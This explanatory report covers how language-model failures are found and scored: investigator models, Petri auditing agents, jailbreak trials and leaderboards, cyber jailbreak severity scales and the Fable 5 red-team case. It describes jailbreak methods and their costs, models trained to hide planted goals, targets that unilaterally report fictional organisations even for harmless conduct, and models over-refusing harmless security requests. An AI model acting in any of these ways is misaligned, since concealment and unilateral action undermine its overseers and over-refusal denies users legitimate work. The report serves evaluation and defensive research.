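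Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. For several combinations, the researchers tested only college chemistry but appear to have calculated the drop from the score on all subjects. The same unrestricted word attack lowers Qwen2 7B's score by 22 points in one table and 5 in another. The clearest result is therefore for Mistral, where both references stayed level or improved.

Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge that replacing words can subtly change a question's meaning. The rule for the two reference models offers some protection, because if both still give the official answer, that suggests the edited question can still be answered. This is weaker evidence than a human check, since both models could make the same guess.

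Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a separate language model to write selective paraphrases. After three rounds, these paraphrases lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 81% to 71%. Running the method in reverse raised it to 86% and lowered another model's score by 16 points. A benchmark's maintainer could therefore favour one model by rewording questions under the pretext of cleaning them up. To make a public ranking harder to manipulate, they recommend that its owner draw wordings at random from a large pool, replace them regularly and let outsiders audit each version.

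### Models trained to write the tests

Editing an existing question finds only failures on similar questions. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier to flag bad replies. Li and colleagues later trained an "investigator" model that takes a description of an unwanted response and writes a prompt to elicit it.

The researchers first send ordinary prompts to the target model and collect its responses. They train the investigator on these pairs in reverse, so that it learns to predict the prompt from the response. Next, the investigator writes several prompts for each response the researchers want, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the prompts that make the target more likely to produce that response. This step needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients.

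The full objective, which training increases, has three parts:

E[log *p*_m(*y* | *x*)] + β₁*H*(*p*_θ) + β₂E[log *p*_m(*x*)]

Here *m* is the target, *p*_θ is the investigator, *x* is its prompt and *y* is the wanted response. The first term rewards prompts that produce *y*. The entropy *H* measures how varied the investigator's prompts are. The last term rewards prompts to which the target assigns high probability, which favours fluent language over nonsensical strings of tokens. The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weights of variety and fluency.

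Without enough weight on variety, the investigator's prompts often told the target to repeat the wanted text. Such prompts produce the right words but show only that the target can copy. Li and colleagues therefore ran several rounds, each penalizing prompts that the earlier rounds were likely to write. In a test on ordinary web text, DPO alone reduced entropy from 0.90 to 0.40, and combining the rounds raised it to 1.43.

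To look for invented facts, the researchers drew 3,600 targets from wrong answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. One target was to get Llama 3.1 8B to support the claim that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls. The investigator generated a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. An ordinary user could plausibly ask this, and it doesn't contain the false claim. Llama's response was that the cape's colour and movement are designed to stimulate the animal's instinct to charge.

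The investigator succeeded on 85% of the targets, but it had 25 attempts at each one. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 7.3% per prompt would produce that result. It had already reached 82% after the first training step, so the later steps added little on this task. Most of its success came from fluent guessing and repeated tries.

The grader was another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model under test. It may well make the same factual errors as the target, such as a false claim about bulls, although here it only had to decide whether a response supported a given claim. The correct behaviour is also unclear in some cases. To get the model to say that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. The model continued in the same style and described an enzyme in the vampire's saliva, which counted as a hallucination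 even though a reader might call it fiction.

Rare failures pose a further difficulty. If a behaviour appears in one response out of 10,000, a search that samples ten responses per prompt will see it about once in 1,000 prompts, and the investigator has almost nothing to learn from. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, the speaker describes drawing responses from a separate "proposal" model instead. A standard bound of this kind is

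log *P*(behaviour | *x*) ≥ E_q[log *p*_m(*y* | *x*) + log *r*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)]

where *q* is the proposal model, which exhibits the behaviour often, and *r*(*y*) is the grader's score for response *y*. The right-hand side can improve gradually even while the target never shows the behaviour in a sample. Transluce's own summary, on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, says that it used its bound to train agents to write realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

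Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) applied automated search to six newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, in *WeirdChat*. They published more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour, with over 175,000 graded transcripts. One search method evolved prompts using access to the model's internals, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked in English to analyse a moral dilemma about a lifeboat. Other models invented a name for the user or claimed to have a body, and some gave dangerous advice. Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many responses to estimate how often each behaviour occurs, and found rates from about 1% to nearly 100%.

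They also had to repair their graders, because a search finds prompts that are scored wrongly as readily as prompts that make the model fail. An early grader for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People labelled transcripts that the search had found, and a language model revised the grading instructions until the grader consistently matched the labels. Agreement on those transcripts doesn't establish the grader's error rate for the whole catalogue.

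Even a good grader can produce mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses are real failures, and the grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 110 responses, about 100 of which are harmless. The share of false alarms may be higher still if the search has come to favor harmless responses that the grader mistakes for failures. Among the searches described here, the clearest measurement of this problem comes from CatAttack, where a hand check confirmed only about half of the apparent successes.

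### Auditing agents

An investigator model writes a single prompt, while an auditing agent can hold a conversation, set up documents and tools, and change its approach after each reply. Anthropic's open-source program *Petri* (2025) uses such an agent. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to explore, called a "seed". One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the tools, and it can rewind the conversation to try something else. The target model responds as it would to a real user, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception and encouragement of a user's delusions.

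In the first test, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, producing 555 conversations and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, but it considers comparisons between models generally informative.

In one set of cases, the auditor placed each target inside a fictional organisation, gave it a routine task and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files, without trying to get past a safeguard. Some targets tried to report the organisation to outsiders. To find out why, the researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time. Targets reported less often when senior managers appeared uninvolved, or when the target worked as an assistant answering to a person. Some still tried to report when the supposed wrongdoing was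 harmless, such as pouring clean water into the ocean, although less often. In these harmless cases, the reference behaviour is clearly not to report, since there was no wrongdoing.

Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the judge, but says it sometimes flags benign behaviour and misses subtle problems. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's models milder scores than other judges did, which suggests some bias towards its own developer's models. In tests of whether a target would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, some early auditors' prompts included leading questions about which authorities should know, so the tests measured obedience instead.

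*Petri* can't show how many failures it misses, because nobody knows every failure of a real model. Researchers can estimate how much an agent misses by planting a flaw in a model and asking the agent to find it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, earlier work at Anthropic, an agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Most audits would still miss the goal at that rate, even though this agent could also inspect the model's training data and internals. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to a collection of models with planted behaviours. Its agent did best with tools that generate many varied prompts and return the responses. These tools don't need access to the model's internals.

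Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. It also added a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, partly because models may behave differently when they notice a test. The changes made some traps so subtle that several targets overlooked them. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best overall results in the comparison. Anthropic made both the test and one of the two top models, but it used judges from three companies, which gives some protection against favouritism.

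Anthropic has since handed *Petri*'s development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that specialises in evaluation, so that the tool would be independent of any AI developer. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the handover and the release of *Petri 3.0* in May 2026. An add-on called Dish can now run the audits inside real products. According to PyPI's *Dish* page, these include the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, with their own system prompts and tools. *Petri 3.0* also includes Bloom, which generates many scenarios for one chosen behaviour. In its *Petri Bloom* documentation, Meridian Labs asks users to cite the full starting configuration with their results, because a different configuration produces different tests.

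### Whether contrived failures matter

These methods find different kinds of failure. Gradient searches with few limits tend to find unreadable strings. Investigator models find fluent prompts, some of them odd, like the vampire story. Auditing agents find situations in which no single sentence causes the failure, such as a set of company files that includes a misleading memo.

A failure on a string nobody would type matters little for everyday reliability. The overall failure rate is the sum of *u*(*x*)·*f*(*x*) over all prompts, where *u*(*x*) is the share of users' messages that consist of prompt *x* and *f*(*x*) is the model's failure rate on it. A string that always causes an error adds nothing to this sum if nobody sends it, but a common type of question that the model gets wrong 1% of the time produces 1,000 bad answers for every 100,000 people who ask it.

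One response is to restrict the search to fluent prompts. Cao and colleagues had people correct every paraphrase, and set aside work on damaged text, where they expected performance to fall. Li and colleagues automated the restriction by including a fluency term in their objective. A stricter version would reject any prompt for which log *p*(*x*) is below a set limit. Failures on fluent prompts are harder to dismiss, and the prompts themselves are harder to block with a gibberish filter.

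A fluent prompt may still be one that users are unlikely to send. The *p*(*x*) in these formulas comes from a language model, which can give a high probability to a well-written vampire story that no user has ever sent. It also gives longer prompts a lower probability because they contain more tokens, so a fixed minimum for *p*(*x*) would exclude many long, ordinary messages. Estimating *u*(*x*) properly requires records of what people ask, since the messages a model writes when it plays a user can differ greatly from real ones. Messages from *Petri*'s auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as messages in a large collection of human chats, and contained 5.8 times as many questions.

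The objection that ordinary users wouldn't write such a prompt is also weaker when an attacker could benefit from the failure. Even without an attacker, a contrived prompt can disprove a claim that a model ignores irrelevant text.

### Training on the failures found

Once a search has produced thousands of failures, a developer can add those prompts to the model's training data, paired with the right answers. This is much more certain to fix the old failures than to prevent new ones. Yang and colleagues' results are encouraging, since training on strong distractors also helped with problems unlike those in the training set.

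Cao and colleagues had less success with paraphrases. They trained three Llama 2 models on 10,000 prompts and their paraphrases to respond consistently to different wordings of the same request. The score on the worst wording of each request rose from 4.8% to 6.0% for the middle-sized model but fell for the other two, and the average score fell for all three. The researchers suspect the models overfitted to their own outputs, some of which were poor. The training included no correct answers, so training on corrected failures could still work better.

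Averaging the model's next-token probabilities over all eleven wordings and generating a single response gave a much larger improvement without any training. For Llama 2 70B, the worst score rose from 9.4% to 31.4%. Much of this gain occurs because all eleven wordings receive the same response, so the worst and average scores must be equal. The method also multiplies the computation needed, and it lowered the middle-sized model's average score by 6.7 points.

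The investigator experiments suggest why fixing known failures may not be enough. In the search for false claims, each round penalised prompts similar to those from earlier rounds, much as if the developer had already blocked them. The success rate stayed at about 84% in all three rounds. Combining the rounds, which gave 75 attempts per target, raised it to 93%. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that different strategies suit different targets, though more attempts with a single strategy would also have helped. The model being tested did not change between rounds, so the experiment can't show how far training on the earlier prompts would have generalised to the new ones.

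Training can also make failures harder to find without removing them. *AuditBench* includes models trained to conceal their planted behaviours, which made those behaviours harder for the auditing agent to find. Ordinary training on failures isn't meant to hide them, but a developer who sees fewer failures afterwards still has to rule that out. The original *Petri* seeds have been public since October 2025, so a better score on them could come from training on those situations or from a more general improvement.

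A fair test would run a new search on the retrained model, with the same number of attempts as before and preferably a different method. If the old prompts no longer work but the new search succeeds as often as the first, the training has fixed the model's responses to those particular prompts without removing the weakness.

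## Trials of deployed safeguards

A jailbreak trial tests whether a jailbreak can get past a product's safeguards. The testers write a set of harmful requests, send them plainly to check that the product refuses, and then send them again with an attempted jailbreak. The plain requests are a baseline, like the clean questions in an accuracy experiment. If the product complies with a plain request, its later compliance isn't evidence that the jailbreak worked.

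### Scoring compliance

A jailbreak trial compares each response with a refusal or a safe partial answer. A response can differ from these without helping anyone, as when a model opens with "Sure, here's how" and then offers only generalities. A model may also apologise first and then supply everything the attacker wanted.

Some early graders checked responses for stock refusal phrases and counted any response without one as a successful attack, even if it agreed to help but gave nothing useful. In 2024, Souly and colleagues published the StrongREJECT benchmark, partly to correct this. Its grader gives no credit for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the response is, so a willing but vague response scores low.

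*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of commercial models by the non-profit FAR.AI, scores each response from 0 to 1 on three measures: how fully the model complied, how relevant the response is to the original request, and what share of a prepared list of harmful details it contains. A jailbreak succeeds only if the first two scores reach 0.75 and the third reaches 0.5. A response that scores 0.9 for both compliance and relevance but contains only two of ten listed details therefore does not count as a successful jailbreak.

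OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scores the responses. To check it, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand, and its scores matched their labels on 89%. It counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so its errors mostly make safeguards look stronger than they are.

Nobody checked whether the harmful details were true. The people who labelled the responses weren't weapons experts, and judged only whether a response was specific enough for an expert to assess. The lists of details came from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Timm and colleagues had jailbroken. A detailed, confident and wrong response can therefore count as a success. The team notes that earlier research found a "jailbreak tax", in which jailbroken models gave worse answers, but cites newer work showing that the effect disappears as models become more capable.

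### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale AI, pairs each of its 500 harmful prompts with a harmless version, so that a product can't do well by refusing everything. The prompts cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. Experts wrote the prompts, along with four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading each response.

A trial might pair a request for an email that impersonates a bank with a request for a leaflet that teaches customers to recognise such emails. A filter based on subject would block both, while one that distinguishes their purposes would block only the first. If the harmless requests were about an unrelated subject such as baking, the trial would not expose this flaw in the subject-based filter.

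Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, ranks models by an average risk score, which measures how readily they produce potentially harmful content. It also reports an over-refusal score, which measures how often they refuse harmless versions of the prompts. Lower is better for both. The table shows some of the scores published in September 2025, all for models that are now old.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
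|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (with thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89 |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 61.68 | 1.58 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini have nearly the same risk score, but Haiku's over-refusal score is more than twice as high. DeepSeek R1 almost never refused a harmless request and had the worst risk score. But caution doesn't explain all the differences, because Claude Opus 4 did better than Haiku on both scores.

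Scale AI has a commercial interest in this market. It sells data and testing to model developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Meta's Llama models appear in the same ranking.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that all developers publish the share of harmless prompts they block alongside their results on harmful ones. These figures would make it easier to interpret trials that don't pair harmful prompts with harmless ones, including FAR.AI's.

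### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' leading models through paid APIs. The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team sent each model 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together. The team fixed all the attacks in advance, and none adapted to a model's responses beyond an occasional scripted follow-up message.

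The 360 harmful requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber), with 72 in each. Half stated a harmful aim openly. The other half were technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts reviewed each of these. For chemistry and explosives, the experts sometimes disagreed about whether a request was clearly harmful, since the same knowledge has legitimate uses. But almost every model refused almost all of these requests when the team asked plainly.

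Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations first. In each domain, a combination had to succeed on four of eight requests, and then on half of 24 others, before they ran it on all 72. They call a combination a universal jailbreak for that domain if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%). The screening probably discarded few of these, because a combination that works 75% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

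| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert-guided (of 500) | Total (of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 (29.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 (16.6%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain. The totals depend on how many attacks of each kind the team ran. At the same rates, 500 random combinations and 1,000 expert-guided ones would have produced about 800 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 instead of 448. Grok also does not have 448 separate weaknesses, since many of the combinations share building blocks and one repair might stop many of them.

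The grader's errors also affect the counts. If it misses 23.6% of real successes, a combination that works on every request will score about 76%, barely above the 75% needed to count as a universal jailbreak. In biology the grader missed 33%, so the same combination would score 67% and wouldn't count. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5, compared with ten on the older Grok 4.3. Since those ten reached the threshold, the grader doesn't miss a third of the successes of every combination, but the zero is still weak evidence that Grok's biological safeguards improved. False alarms can't explain the high counts in other domains, because even in chemistry, where they were most common, the grader marked only 7.6% of failed attempts as successes, far below the threshold.

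The random search cost an estimated $58 or so per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI estimates that finding one on the other two models would cost more than $14,000, if the method can find one at all. These amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain tested. The technical report doesn't support this, because it counts a combination as universal even if it works in only one domain, and most of those found by the random search worked in only one.

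The announcement also says that all four models faced identical conditions, but the team screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have put the two strongest models at a disadvantage.

The design doesn't show how many harmless requests the strongest models refuse. Anthropic says it set a larger safety margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, and that the model still blocks a large fraction of low-risk security work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Some of Fable 5's resistance to cyber jailbreaks may therefore come from refusing most security-related requests. FAR.AI's counts can't show how much comes from this and how much from recognising attacks.

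FAR.AI does not sell a model, and it sent its findings to the companies before publication so they could correct errors. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, once worked at Google DeepMind, but Google's model did badly in the comparison.

### How far the result depends on the searcher

The random and expert-guided attacks used the same building blocks, models and requests, and differed only in whether the combinations were chosen at random or by one expert. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of attacks that were universal jailbreaks was 1.8% with random choice and 46.2% with the expert. Timm and colleagues say that the expert-guided attacks produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks on the two weaker models. Because the expert had half as many tries, the increase per attack was about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

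The red-teamer had to spread the 500 attacks evenly over the 23 building blocks that carry the harmful request, and didn't tailor them to any model or domain. Someone free to concentrate on whatever worked would probably have found more successful attacks, while a less experienced person might have found fewer. The trial had only one red-teamer, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary from person to person.

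Success rates differed much more between random and expert-guided search than their rankings did. Across the ten combinations of domain and model for Grok and Gemini, the rank correlation between the random and expert-guided success rates was 0.93. Random search therefore takes little effort to find the weakest safeguards, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a skilled attacker would get past them.

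A different search method can also find successful attacks where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a program to attack the two models without a human expert, with methods that included adaptive search. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to confirm it. The most effective kind of attack succeeded on 5.0% of harmful requests to Fable 5 and 8.5% of those to Opus 4.8.

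These results are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, because FAR.AI asked whether one fixed technique works on three quarters of a domain, while an adaptive program can try something different for every request. Success that takes a different approach for each request may be enough for an attacker who needs a single answer, but probably not for one who needs help with every step of a long project. Timm and colleagues consider adaptive methods particularly effective against the best-defended models, but left them out of their comparison because these methods cost much more to run.

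### Gray Swan's tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers many more models. Its attacks come from public competitions in which large numbers of people try to break AI systems. The company keeps the test items private to prevent developers from training on them.

The tracker's jailbreak results cover safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, with scores for 54 models on each. A score is the chance that a safeguard fails within one attempt. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological ones, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4% for chemical requests. FAR.AI's percentages instead give the share of techniques that work on most of a domain, so its 6.3% for Grok 4.5 and the tracker's 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon don't indicate similar protection.

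The tracker tests prompt injection separately. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers took over Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, the best result, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%, the worst. Argon's 2.3% isn't directly comparable with Neon's 5.7% for jailbreaks, which allows only one try. If every try had an independent 5.7% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 59% of the time. The tries aren't independent, since some requests are easier to get through than others, but iAfrica reports that the chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

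Gray Swan has closer commercial ties to the companies it ranks than FAR.AI does. It sells private red teaming to AI developers, which it advertises on its page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing institutes helped write its prompt-injection research (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Zico Kolter, its co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

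Gray Swan (2026) says in its press release that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The jailbreak and prompt-injection tests aren't among the 12 benchmarks it made with Nvidia. Nvidia also came last, which suggests that the partnership didn't get it a good score. A milder bias would be harder to detect, because outsiders can't rerun a test whose items are private.

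### Two scales for severity

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale is meant to rate how much harm a jailbreak makes possible, which a success rate does not measure. The company published it in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over a jailbreak of Fable 5. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

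In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The table compares the four ratings in each framework.

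| Rating | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 (each rated 0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | 0 if existing tools do as well; 3 if the model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on a single vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 if it works in at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
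| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person must steer it; 3 if a novice can carry out an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; the maximum if it is public | 0 if it requires great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure; 3 if anyone can look it up |

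Both frameworks add up the ratings. This makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, as Anthropic intends by calling its levels exponential. If each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak with five points would be nine times as serious as one with three. But a rating of zero would then leave the risk unchanged, so a public, easy technique that gave attackers nothing new could still reach a high total. Anthropic prevents this by stopping the calculation when capability gain is zero. The Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the score.

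Anthropic lets reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software, if the problem can't be fixed soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

FAR.AI's results cover only part of either scale. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 costs $24, which suggests a high rating for ease of discovery. But it didn't measure how much more the responses would let an attacker do than existing tools do, so the results can't be rated for capability gain, which both scales treat as decisive.

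### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

To illustrate capability gain, Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell, a real software flaw that became public in December 2021. The flaw affected Log4j, a component that a great many programs used to record their activity.

Two versions of the example are set in December 2021, with no other tool or model able to find Log4Shell. The jailbreak gives its user something unavailable elsewhere, so capability gain is above zero and the other three ratings count. Software worldwide is exposed, and the attacker could strike before anyone knew it needed repair.

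In the third version, someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Scoring stops when the capability gain is zero, so the rating would be the same even if the technique were public and a beginner could use it.

The model behaves identically in all three versions. The rating changes because capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than without it, and what the attacker can do without it has increased. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and an old rating is a poor guide to the severity of the same jailbreak a few years later. The Forum's baseline changes in the same way.

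### Objections to the scales

When jailbreaks are rated against a moving baseline of existing tools, a jailbreak of one company's model can look harmless because another company's safeguards are weak. Suppose two models can find the same dangerous flaw, and both can be jailbroken. Each jailbreak adds nothing beyond what the other provides, so both could be rated zero, although fixing both would take the capability away from attackers. Anthropic lists scanners, public attack software and "comparable publicly deployed resources" among existing tools, but doesn't say whether a competitor's model counts if an attacker has to jailbreak it first. FAR.AI easily broke two of the four models, so whether jailbroken models count could determine many ratings.

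The scales are meant to set priorities. A company with ten reports and time to repair one should start with the jailbreak that gives attackers something new. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that companies should still deal with it through their usual policies and security ratings. FAR.AI's minimum standard also covers such jailbreaks, because it depends on whether a model withstands known attacks, regardless of what other models allow. The problem would become serious if a regulator or customer treated "informational" as permission to leave a safeguard broken.

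The draft may also undervalue help for beginners. Its rating for capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak is useful to experts as well as novices, and its rating for ease of use concerns skill with language models, not with cyberattacks. Someone who has never run a scanner could gain a lot from a model that finds Log4Shell and explains what to do next. This objection doesn't apply to some attacks because beginners can already buy them as a service. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic, which anyone can pay a black-market site to do. For attacks that nobody sells this way, a jailbreak could still increase the number of people able to carry them out.

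Under Anthropic's draft, a technique gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the rating will rise if the secret leaks, even though the model hasn't changed. That is reasonable for judging the danger on a given day, but a company that postponed the repair because of a low rating would be relying on the reporter's silence. The company would also need a good way to receive reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* says that developers often provide no clear route to the right team, and that its authors had to approach personal contacts.

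Both scales cover only cyberattacks, so they don't apply to four of FAR.AI's five domains. AI Frontiers points out that Anthropic has an open reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks but a restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Extending the scales wouldn't be simple, because a tester can run a scanner to see whether it finds Log4Shell but has no equally quick and safe way to establish what a would-be poisoner could already do without a model.

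The companies whose products will be rated are also writing the rating rules. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* raised this concern about Anthropic's draft. Several competitors share authorship of the Forum's version, which is open to public comment. This addresses the complaint about one company's influence, but all the members still have an interest in low ratings. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for about two decades to rate software flaws. Much of a software rating depends on facts that outsiders can check. Capability gain is harder to check because it depends on a comparison with every other tool and model available that month, and the developer may be the only one with both the jailbreak and the means to make that comparison.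 An outside body could check the result if the developer had to publish which alternatives it tested.

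## Red-team exercises and the Claude Fable 5 case

The dispute that led Anthropic to draft its severity scale began in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5, partly by hand. Red teaming by people is slower than automated search and harder to repeat, but a person can recognise a failure that nobody has written a grader for. For instance, someone asking a travel assistant about a refund may notice that it has quoted another customer's booking.

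### How an exercise runs

The organiser first decides which version of the product to test, which harms to look for, what tools the testers may use and what counts as a failure. Recruitment depends on these decisions. Crowdworkers can produce thousands of conversations, but a chemist is needed to judge whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner. Testers record the whole conversation and the settings, because the developer has to reproduce a failure before repairing it. After the repair, the same testers should try again with different wording.

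The number of hours spent on testing does not measure how much of a model's possible behaviour was tested. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Amazon reported its much narrower finding within three days of the release.

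### Crowds and competitions

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first large red-team exercises on language models, run by Anthropic. Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and try to make it produce something harmful. At each turn the model gave two responses, and the worker continued from the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

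The researchers compared four kinds of model, and only those trained on people's ratings of responses became harder to attack as they got larger. The others were a plain model, a model prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a model that generated 16 responses and showed the two that a scoring program rated least harmful. This last kind was the hardest to attack at every size, but often because it gave evasive answers.

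The workers found offensive language and subtler failures, such as unethical advice that involved no violence. The success scores are less reliable than one might expect from the number of attacks, because a small minority of workers wrote most of the attacks, and people who reread a sample often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Public competitions are now far larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The agents had rules to follow in 44 realistic settings, and a little over 60,000 attacks, about 3%, made one break a rule. Even at that rate, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

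### Why people do it

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attack language models. Most said they were motivated by curiosity and fun, and some worried about the harm models could do. The researchers sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, including changes of language, rhetorical pressure and fictional settings. The interviewees worked largely by trial and error and borrowed freely from one another's discoveries.

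A small set of interviews can show that a method or motive exists, but not how common it is. If 10% of all attackers had a particular motive, a random sample of 28 would miss it only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁸). But people who agree to talk to researchers aren't a random sample, and a fraudster has good reason to decline. Inie and colleagues define red teaming as non-malicious, which fits the people they interviewed but doesn't show what share of attackers mean harm.

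### Fable 5 from release to removal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. In the *Fortune* article *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) wrote that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first told Anthropic.

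On Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign nationals living there and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

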